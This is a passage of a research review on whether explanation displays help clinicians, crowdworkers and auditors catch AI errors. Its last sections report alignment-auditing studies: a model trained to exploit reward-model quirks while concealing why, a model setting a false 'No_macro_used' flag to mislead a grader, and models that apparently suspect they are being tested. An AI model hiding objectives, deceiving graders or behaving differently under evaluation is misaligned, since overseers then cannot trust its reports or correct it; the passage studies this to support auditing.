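In the example, the gain is 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. It disappears when the model is right half the time, and becomes a loss when the model is right less often than that. An experiment with an accurate model can therefore make an explanation look useful when the explanation has only made people follow the model more often.

People may also accept a wrong output because they would have made the same mistake on their own. To find out how often this happens, researchers need a group that works without the model.

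### Believing wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of static displays for image classifiers, with 50 online workers in each. Two of the four displays were heat maps, one made with Grad-CAM and one with BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of a picture. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the picture to *prototypes*, patches from training images that the classifier treats as typical.

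In one task, participants saw a photograph, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the name of the predicted class so that participants had to use the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

| Display and photographs | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
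| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 points |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 points |

Whichever display they saw, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The studies can't establish Kim and colleagues' conclusion that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when they are wrong, because no group went without explanations. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. People may simply assume that a classifier is usually right. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants expected correct answers about two thirds of the time, even though half of them never saw a heat map.

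A second task tested more directly whether people could tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the chance level of 25%. Kim and colleagues also asked which of the four the classifier had chosen. Even when the classifier was wrong, participants identified its choice 53.6% of the time.

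Participants therefore learned more from the maps about which answer the classifier favored than about whether that answer was right. We should expect this from a faithful heat map, because it highlights whatever supported the answer, even when the answer is wrong.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to how Kim and colleagues tested the prototype displays. Kim's team hid the activation values, grouped the prototypes by class, which many of these classifiers don't do, and asked for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. They had simplified the displays because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. The objection weakens the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree but doesn't affect the heat map results.

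Participants valued the explanations highly despite their poor results. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones, so they were willing to give up more accuracy where errors would do more harm. The questions were hypothetical, and people may want explanations for reasons other than catching errors.

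### Comparing explanations with a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) included the comparison that Kim and colleagues' studies lacked. Online workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions, about as often as people working alone, so copying it would barely improve their accuracy. In the review tasks, workers also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI alone.

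Every group with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a static highlight on the most influential words, computed with LIME, which estimates importance by altering the input and observing the output. For the test questions, it was a short argument written by a researcher. Neither kind of explanation showed the network's activations.

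On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

When the AI was right, people who saw an explanation of its answer tended to do better than those who saw only its confidence, but when it was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and the test questions. The averages did not show this difference. The worked example has the same pattern, with an explanation raising acceptance of both correct and incorrect outputs.

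The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes in this task. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, so they could see the AI fail and learn to rely on it less.

Participants' comments suggest why explanations did so little to expose errors. In a sample, 42% of people who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% described checking the AI's reasoning. Another 9% used the highlights to read faster. Someone who skims the highlighted praise at the start of a review may miss a complaint at the end.

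Later work found a similar pattern with language models. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which explanations generally increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. None of these studies shows that a live display of activations would have the same effect, but they show why a display isn't necessarily helpful just because people accept more of a model's answers.

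### Explanations without content

If an explanation makes people more compliant without helping them spot errors, an empty one might increase compliance just as much. Social psychologists have found that people comply more often with a request that comes with a justification, even one that conveys no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested empty explanations in a prototype that recommended food. They divided 30 people into three groups, which saw a real explanation, an empty one or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones.

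With so few people, similar ratings are weak evidence that the explanations were equally persuasive. If each group had ten members, the true difference between two groups would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so it could have missed a considerable advantage for real explanations. The result is also about how much trust people reported, not how often they accepted bad recommendations.

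Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found behavioural evidence against the idea that seeing inside a model makes people trust it too much. Participants guessed whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, with help from an AI. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than with no explanation, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. People have opinions about songs, which may make them harder to persuade than users who have no idea of the right answer.

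Explanations can also lower trust without good reason. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with static explanations of individual answers. When the explanations made little sense to them, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had seen its results.

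A classifier might identify birds reliably from a texture that people find meaningless. An accurate heat map of that texture would make the classifier look worse than it is, while the edge-like maps that failed the sanity checks of 2018 would look more sensible because they trace the bird. A company that chose its display by asking users which one they trusted could easily choose the less faithful map.

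### Does a picture of the mechanism persuade by itself?

Psychologists have studied a similar question about neuroscience. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. Some explanations included a written statement about the brain, without pictures, that was irrelevant to their logic. Non-experts, including students in a neuroscience course, found explanations with these statements more satisfying, especially when the explanations were bad. Neuroscience experts did not share this preference.

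In the same year, McCabe and Castel reported in *Seeing is Believing* that people rated the scientific reasoning in short articles more highly when the articles came with a brain image than when they came with a bar chart or no image. This result supported the popular idea that a picture of a mechanism makes any claim about it more credible.

The effect of brain images did not replicate. Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people for *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*. When they combined their results with the original data, the images had little or no influence. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) did replicate the effect of the text. They found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing, and that adding brain images made no further difference.

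Applied to dashboards, these studies suggest that a label such as "honesty" may persuade people more than the chart around it. Lay readers can't check either a trait score or a brain scan, so the comparison is reasonable in that respect. But Weisberg and colleagues deliberately used irrelevant neuroscience, whereas a dashboard's readings come from the run that produced the output and may be informative. Their participants also rated prewritten text, while a chat user keeps seeing new readings and can compare them with the chatbot's replies.

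The brain studies therefore provide a hypothesis about dashboards but no evidence of how strongly dashboards persuade people. Researchers could test the hypothesis by showing some people a coloured chart and others the same labels and scores in a plain list. The 2025 finding that people who saw the sunburst chart had higher trust is doubtful, and any difference could have come from the labels, the picture or neither.

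### When trust falls and reliance does not

Some displays make people more cautious. PaperTrail, a system by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, helps researchers check a language model's answers against the scientific papers they are based on. It splits the answer and the papers into separate claims, then marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer omits. It shows the model's sources but not its activations.

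Twenty-six researchers did two editing tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with an interface that showed ordinary source citations. In each task, they questioned a language model about papers and then edited a text it had written. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they relied on its text about as much, and their confidence in their edited versions did not change significantly.

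Martin-Boyle and colleagues think participants kept the model's text to avoid a demanding task. The extra information cluttered the screen, and the participants had limited time. People who see such a display may believe they should check an answer but not have time to do it.

Their measure of reliance may also have missed some corrections. They used the edit distance between the model's text and the participant's version, which counts the characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Deleting "not" and the space after it can reverse a scientific claim by changing only four characters, while polishing the style can change hundreds without fixing any errors. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would have to count the model's errors that remained in the edited texts.

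### When is it worth checking?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people decide strategically whether to engage with an explanation, weighing the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by doing so. On this account, over-reliance is not an inevitable result of bias.

Suppose a correct answer earns ten cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who always accepts its answer earns eight cents on average, while someone who checks every answer and corrects every error earns ten. Checking therefore adds two cents per answer on average. If people would want three cents for the effort of checking, they will accept the AI's answers unchecked. They will check if an explanation makes checking easy enough that they would do it for one cent, or if the payment doubles, which raises the gain to four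 cents.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment, and explanations reduced it in some conditions. This conflicts with the view that explanations always make people more compliant, but mazes are unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a route drawn in an explanation crosses a wall.

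Most displays of a model's internals don't make answers easier to check in this way. A heat map can show which feathers led a classifier to answer "warbler", but the user still has to identify the bird. A sycophancy score is quick to read but doesn't help anyone check a particular fact. Live highlighting of possibly invented names and dates is more promising, because it shows users what to look up first. But by the same reasoning, users may stop checking anything that isn't highlighted.

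### Making people answer first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether interfaces could make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. They showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. It explained its suggestions with estimates of how much each substitute would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

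Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others got one of three *cognitive forcing* designs. These participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. A further group had no AI. The results below combine the three designs and cover only the task of finding the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

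| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Nearly half of the people without an AI answered these questions correctly, so most of the errors in the second column would not have happened without the AI. The designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole decision, including the choice of substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. They also found no significant differences among the three designs, so the study doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

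Across all questions, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the total by almost five points. The shortfall could be chance, or people may have rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. If they did, the designs made people more sceptical in general and did less to improve their ability to spot errors.

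Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the interfaces they trusted and liked least, so a company that follows user ratings would probably drop the safer design. A 30-second delay before each output also adds 50 minutes of work per 100 outputs.

The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. In the half that enjoyed it more, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The people who gained most also reported less trust in the AI under the forcing designs and liked those designs less.

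Answering first suits a safety auditor, who could record a judgement of a transcript before opening the chart of trait scores. It suits a chat user less well, because people often ask chatbots questions they don't have an answer to.

Buçinca and colleagues also suggest that asking people to predict a model's output makes them pay attention, much as a forcing design does. Studies of whether people understand displays often use prediction tasks, so people may understand the displays better in these studies than in ordinary use.

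### Training and feedback

Short instructions do not seem to be enough to prevent overtrust. Kim and colleagues explained each display in plain language and showed participants one correct and one wrong prediction as examples, but participants still believed most of the wrong predictions. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had a tutorial and still missed most of the planted faults. Neither study compared trained people with untrained ones, so they don't show how much a longer course would help.

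Feedback after each answer changes behaviour, but not always for the better. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, one participant in the book review task stopped following the AI after it led to two wrong answers. A participant in the beer review task made several mistakes alone and then decided to follow the AI every time. Both had learned something about how often the AI was right, but no one can use that to work out which particular answers to reject.

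Feedback may also correct people's view of their own understanding. When Kim and colleagues told participants how well they had done, participants' average rating of how well they understood the display fell from 3.8 to 3.5, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". Several said they had expected a better score. But feedback requires correct answers, which reviewers don't have in ordinary use. An organisation could mix test cases with known answers into reviewers' work, though preparing and reviewing these cases would take time.

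### Showing the error rate

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested how laypeople respond to a model's stated accuracy. The researchers measured trust by people's ratings and by how often they changed their predictions to match the model's. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed in practice affected their trust. A stated accuracy figure can correct people's general impression of a model, but it can't help them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones because it is the same for every output.

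A confidence score for each answer can do more. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI made seven of its eight mistakes on the half of the reviews where it was less confident. Its error rate was 28% on that half and 4% on the other. Some participants used the score in a simple rule, such as accepting any answer with a confidence above 85%. The network's original scores were unreliable, so Bansal and colleagues first corrected them using data with known answers.

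Bansal and colleagues also designed an explanation that highlighted evidence for the AI's answer and, only when the AI's confidence was low, evidence for the alternative as well. People did agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. That helps only if they can then find the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

Buçinca and colleagues got a similar result with a warning that told participants how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain. Participants did not do significantly better with this warning than with the explanation alone.

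All of these figures describe the model's errors, but a dashboard has errors too. For instance, Obeso and colleagues' probes can produce more false alarms than correct highlights when most items in an answer are genuine. A warning about this could discourage users from treating each highlight as proof, but it would also have to mention the invented items that the probes miss. None of the experiments described here tested such a warning, and the ratio of false alarms to correct highlights would change with the number of invented items in an answer.

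The evidence on related warnings for language models is mixed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' review of earlier studies reports that simple, permanent disclaimers can be effective. Uncertainty cues on individual tokens reduced over-reliance, but they often slowed users down and did not reliably help them accept correct answers while rejecting wrong ones. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on correct ones. PaperTrail's more detailed display of sources had no such effect on behaviour, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared it with an interface that already had citations.

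### Adding a written explanation

Designers can also add text that explains what a display shows. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this with 128 people in August 2026. Each person saw seven static displays twice, once with a written explanation and once without. Two were heat maps, one for a biography and one for a photograph of a circuit board, and the other five were plots for models that make predictions from tables of data.

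OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the explanations from the pictures and some background on each model. The text covered the model's task, the type of display, how to read the display, an interpretation of the example, an analogy and the practical implications. After each display, participants rated on a five-point scale how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

With the text, average self-rated understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Trust rose for 56% of people, stayed the same for 23% and fell for 20%. People who rarely used explanation tools had the largest increases in both understanding and trust.

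The trust result depends on each person comparing the two versions. Half of the participants started with the written explanations and half without them, so Truss and colleagues could also compare the two groups before anyone had seen both versions. Understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text, but trust was only 0.10 points higher (p = .40). This comparison is less precise, so people who only ever see the version with text might still trust the model more.

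The increase in trust closely followed the increase in self-rated understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that people may have understood the displays better, or that a logical-sounding text may have given them an illusion of understanding. The researchers did not test comprehension or ask participants to accept or reject predictions, so they could not determine which explanation is right or measure over-reliance.

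The time participants spent on each page gives some reason to suspect an illusion. The explanation of the circuit board was nearly 200 words long and would take most people well over half a minute to read, but half of the participants spent 14.8 seconds or less on that page, including the time to enter their ratings. Many therefore can't have read all of it, yet this display had the largest average gain in self-rated understanding, 0.53 points. They may have read the most useful part, such as the meaning of the colours, or just having an explanation may have reassured them.

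How much reading time the text adds is equally uncertain. Across all seven displays, the median time per page rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds with the text. In an earlier sample of 63 people, who saw explanations by GPT-4o, it rose from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, with a similar gain in trust. Truss and colleagues do not try to explain the difference.

Some of the text also gave people reasons to trust the model that were not in the picture. The circuit board explanation included a result from an earlier study, in which such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Three of the seven explanations contained performance figures. When Truss and colleagues left those three out, the average gain in trust was still 0.22 points, so the figures don't account for most of it.

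GPT-5.6 Sol received a picture of each explanation and a description of the model, but had no access to the model's computation. If a heat map highlighted the wrong part of a circuit board, the text would probably direct the inspector to that part too.

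## Do these displays help professional reviewers catch errors?

Clinicians and safety auditors know more about their subject than most participants in the studies so far, and they are accountable for what they approve. Researchers have tested displays on hundreds of clinicians, nearly always with static heat maps or similar pictures. There is less evidence on auditors, all of it from Anthropic: an exercise with four teams of researchers, a test in which AI agents acted as auditors, and several case studies.

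### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. This transparency protects patients only if clinicians notice bad reasoning. A randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, tested whether they do.

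The study covered in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They reviewed real cases of respiratory failure, including the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician received nine cases. Two had no AI input, to measure how accurate clinicians were on their own (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Six came with AI predictions, three of which were systematically biased (AHRQ PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

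| What the clinician saw | Change from baseline | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 73% |
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 points | 76% |
| Ordinary model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 points | 77% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points | 62% |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 points | 64% |

The difference of about two points between the last two rows was not statistically significant. A clinician who recognised and ignored every biased prediction would have stayed at 73%, so the heat maps recovered at most about a fifth of the loss, and possibly none.

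The maps did show signs of the model's bias. In one patient who did not have pneumonia, the biased model's map highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, and nothing relevant in the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To benefit from the map, they had to understand that the coloured areas had driven the prediction, realise that bones are not evidence of pneumonia, and then make their own diagnosis without relying on the prediction. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating.

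The trial's results also allow a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel a model's benefit. Without heat maps, clinicians' accuracy rose 2.9 points with the ordinary model and fell 11.3 points with the biased one. A model that was biased in one case out of five would therefore give no net benefit, because the average gain (0.8 × 2.9) and the average loss (0.2 × 11.3) would both be about 2.3 points. The losses would also fall on the same group of patients every time, such as those over 80, and a hospital that checked only its overall accuracy would miss them.

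Real biases are usually less blatant than these, so they should be harder to spot. But each clinician in the trial saw only three biased cases. Someone who worked with the same model for months might notice, with or without a heat map, that it predicted pneumonia for every elderly patient.

### Faster agreement with right and wrong advice

In 2022, researchers tested two kinds of explanation on 220 US physicians, 132 of whom were radiologists. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. For about half of the physicians, the assistant drew a box around the part of the X-ray that supported its diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the experiment tested how physicians use explanations,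 not whether explanations reflect what a network computed.

| Correct final diagnoses | With boxes | With a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes made physicians more accurate when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, but each person saw only two such cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

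Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with a box. The researchers combined agreement and speed into a measure of "simple trust", or reliance without verification. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians seemed unaware of this, since their ratings of the advice's usefulness and of their confidence in the diagnosis did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

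When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the final diagnoses were wrong too. Over-reliance may explain many of these errors, but the physicians did not record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so nobody knows how many would have made the same mistakes alone. The study also had no group that received advice without an explanation.

The assistant also displayed a confidence score, chosen at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes only if the score was high, while radiologists did better with them only if it was low. Whether boxes help can therefore depend on the reader's specialty and on the confidence score shown, even when that score is unrelated to the accuracy of the advice.

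### What an explanation adds to a prediction

In Jabbour's trial, showing heat maps alongside the ordinary model's predictions added only 1.5 points to the gain from the predictions alone. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a similar comparison for skin cancer. Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with AI predictions, although 31 of the 109 participants became less accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further (P = 0.34).

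Neurosurgeons showed a similar pattern in a study summarised by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*. Thirty-five of them read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with a gradient heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight, or 15.7% of those in the review, rated as having a low risk of bias.

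The best counter-evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% for those who had explanations and 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output, a significant difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

Both groups detected disease at the same average rate, 90.4%. If balanced accuracy is the usual average of the accuracy on diseased and on healthy images, the whole gain came from the healthy ones. Accuracy there would have risen from about 68% to 77%, because (90.4 + 67.8)/2 = 79.1 and (90.4 + 77.2)/2 = 83.8. The explanations would then have helped radiologists dismiss false alarms without helping them find more lesions. A heat map can more easily help with false alarms because the radiologist can look at the highlighted spot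 and see that nothing is there, while a lesion that the AI has missed may not be highlighted.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who used AI to stage cancer. The interviews suggest that one type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and so catch local errors, but gave them no way to evaluate the logic behind the overall classification. A more abstract type reduced their confidence when they detected errors in the overall decision. They most trusted explanations that resembled clinical reasoning, but these also demanded the most mental effort. Interviews can't establish how many errors each type would reveal in routine work.

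### An accurate model that radiologists distrusted

Professionals can also reject a display. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for a group of genetic muscle disorders. It combines a network that captures the whole scan with one that captures small patches, and produces a heat map from the combined features. On 1,371 magnetic resonance images, the classifier was right about 95% of the time for patients it had not trained on.

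Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience judged five of the heat maps. They called the maps "very broad and generic" and complained of highlights outside the muscle. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model as a whole, and the other two said they tended to distrust it.

The measurements are consistent with their criticism of the maps. A senior radiologist had outlined the diseased tissue in the same five images, and on average only 30% of a map's intensity fell inside the outline, with single maps ranging from 6% to 80%. But a network may legitimately use signs outside the outline, so Abbaspour Onari and colleagues ran a second test that needs no human judgement. They blurred each image step by step, starting with either the most or the least highlighted pixels. If a map is faithful, blurring the most highlighted pixels first should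 lower the model's confidence much faster.

Blurring the highlighted pixels made almost no difference on average (0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1). Results for individual images ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the highlighted pixels mattered most in some scans and least in others. A radiologist looking at a single scan can't tell which of these its map shows. Blurring also creates images unlike those the network was trained on, so this test isn't conclusive.

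The radiologists had good reason to dismiss the maps, but the maps' faults are weak evidence against the predictions. If they had also distrusted every diagnosis, they would have rejected a tool that was usually right. The radiologists did not have to accept or reject any diagnoses in the study. The study also did not measure their trust before they saw the maps, so it can't show that the maps caused the distrust.

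### Highlighted words or a plain percentage?

Reviewers were even less enthusiastic about text displays. In the study by Carvallo and colleagues, five medical experts each classified 200 research abstracts by study design, for example as a systematic review or a randomised trial. Doctors sort papers this way to find the strongest evidence for a treatment. The screen showed the model's suggested category and its probability. Depending on the experimental condition, the abstract also showed attention weights as background shading, as darker or lighter text, or as a bar under each word. After every abstract, the experts rated the helpfulness of the probability and the highlighted words from 1 to 5.

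Ratings for the probability averaged above 4 for every type of article. Ratings for the highlighted words were around 3 at best and often much lower. For systematic reviews, shading averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. For randomised trials, darker text averaged 2.34 and bars 1.62.

This ranking is the reverse of what design theory predicts, which is that bars should communicate the weights best because people compare lengths more precisely than shades. But the experts had to read an abstract, and bars under every word make it harder to read. On a workload questionnaire, they reported more frustration with bars (49.4) than with shading (30.3) or plain text (27.8). They reported the least mental demand with shading (37.2, compared with 46.1 for plain text). Precise comparison also has little value when the underlying number, here an average of attention weights, is a poor guide to what drove the answer.

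The experts rated helpfulness, so we can't tell from the study whether the highlights or the probability led them to catch any errors. There were probably few to catch. The model's precision and recall both averaged 0.97 on its test collection, which would mean about 30 wrong suggestions among the 1,000 classifications, or six per expert. With a model this accurate, a high probability is helpful mostly because a busy reader can take it as a sign that the suggestion is safe to accept.

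### Searching a model for a hidden objective

A safety auditor has to judge what a model might do in conversations that nobody has seen yet, whereas a clinician judges whether one answer is right. Anthropic built a test of this kind of audit in which the correct answer is known. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study of *reward models*, which score answers during training. The documents attributed 52 quirks to all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the quirks and to conceal why. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

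In 2025, four teams of researchers tried to identify a model's undisclosed objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, their success alone doesn't show that looking inside the model was necessary.

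Later accounts suggest that the training data mattered a great deal. Anthropic explains that interpretability tools worked in its earlier experiments by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe automated audits of the same model in which AI agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. They worry that feature displays may have functioned as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Such a search engine would still be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't work for a harmful objective that arose without any documents describing it.

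#### AI agents as auditors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise in 2026 with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into short texts. As the auditor, they used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the original exercise. The agent could talk to the audited model and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. They trained both autoencoders on general text that did not include the invented documents. An audit succeeded if its report established that the audited model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

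Without access to the training data, agents with natural language autoencoders succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits. Agents without them succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it contained chocolate, and ran the autoencoder on the answer. The resulting explanations described the chocolate as an example of known reward model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They displayed features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected the quirks.

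This is a real advantage, but more than five out of six audits still failed. Running more audits would not fully solve the problem. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, ten would include at least one success 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but an auditor of a real model would have no answer key to check which of the ten reports were correct.

Two features of the set-up may also have made the task easier than a real audit:

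- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed both autoencoders at the layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward model bias. At a later layer, the explanations often mentioned the model's individual quirks but never reward models. Someone who audits an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
- Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the reports. The researchers had extended the older grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, and adjusted them until the grades matched their own on 22 reports. There were good reasons for the change, but it favours the kind of evidence that their tool produces.

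It is also unclear where the information in the explanations came from. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the invented Oxford study, and some explanations mentioned the study by name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the tool drew out this latent knowledge. An explanation may therefore include information that comes from the verbalizer and is not in the activation. This matters little if an auditor only wants a lead, but it is a serious problem for claiming that the model was representing its hidden objective when it wrote the recipe.

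A plain text search could work better than any display. When agents could search only documents from early in training, they often typed "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents with the complete training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and spent their time there. Natural language autoencoders helped somewhat, but only in the harder search. They did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found, and mainly helped agents connect a known quirk to its cause.

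### How Anthropic checked its findings in a real audit

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used natural language autoencoders to investigate odd behaviour found in other tests. They had no known correct answers to check their findings against, so they looked for confirmation from other methods. That confirmation was stronger in some cases than in others.

The evidence was strongest for the English questions that got Russian answers, because the researchers found training data that could have produced the habit. When they replaced "vodka" in the user's message with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the switch did not depend on that word. They also counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each case, mentions of the language it switched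 to appeared well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. None of these checks required the explanations to be accurate about the model's thinking.

In the case where the model ignored a rigged tool and reported its own sum, a circuit graph supported the claim that the model had worked out the answer in advance. The explanations also referred to deception, which a safety auditor would care about most. These references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. That reading is sensible, but it rests on the explanations alone, because the graph contained nothing about honesty.

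A similar gap appears in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. During training, the model had to write a program without macros, a kind of coding shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line that set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described this as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Any programmer could have found the false variable by reading the code. The display added a motive, which the researchers could support only indirectly, with their experiment on a different model that involved rewards for even numbers.

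#### Did the model know it was being tested?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which can mislead an audit. According to Anthropic, the explanations showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% on conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

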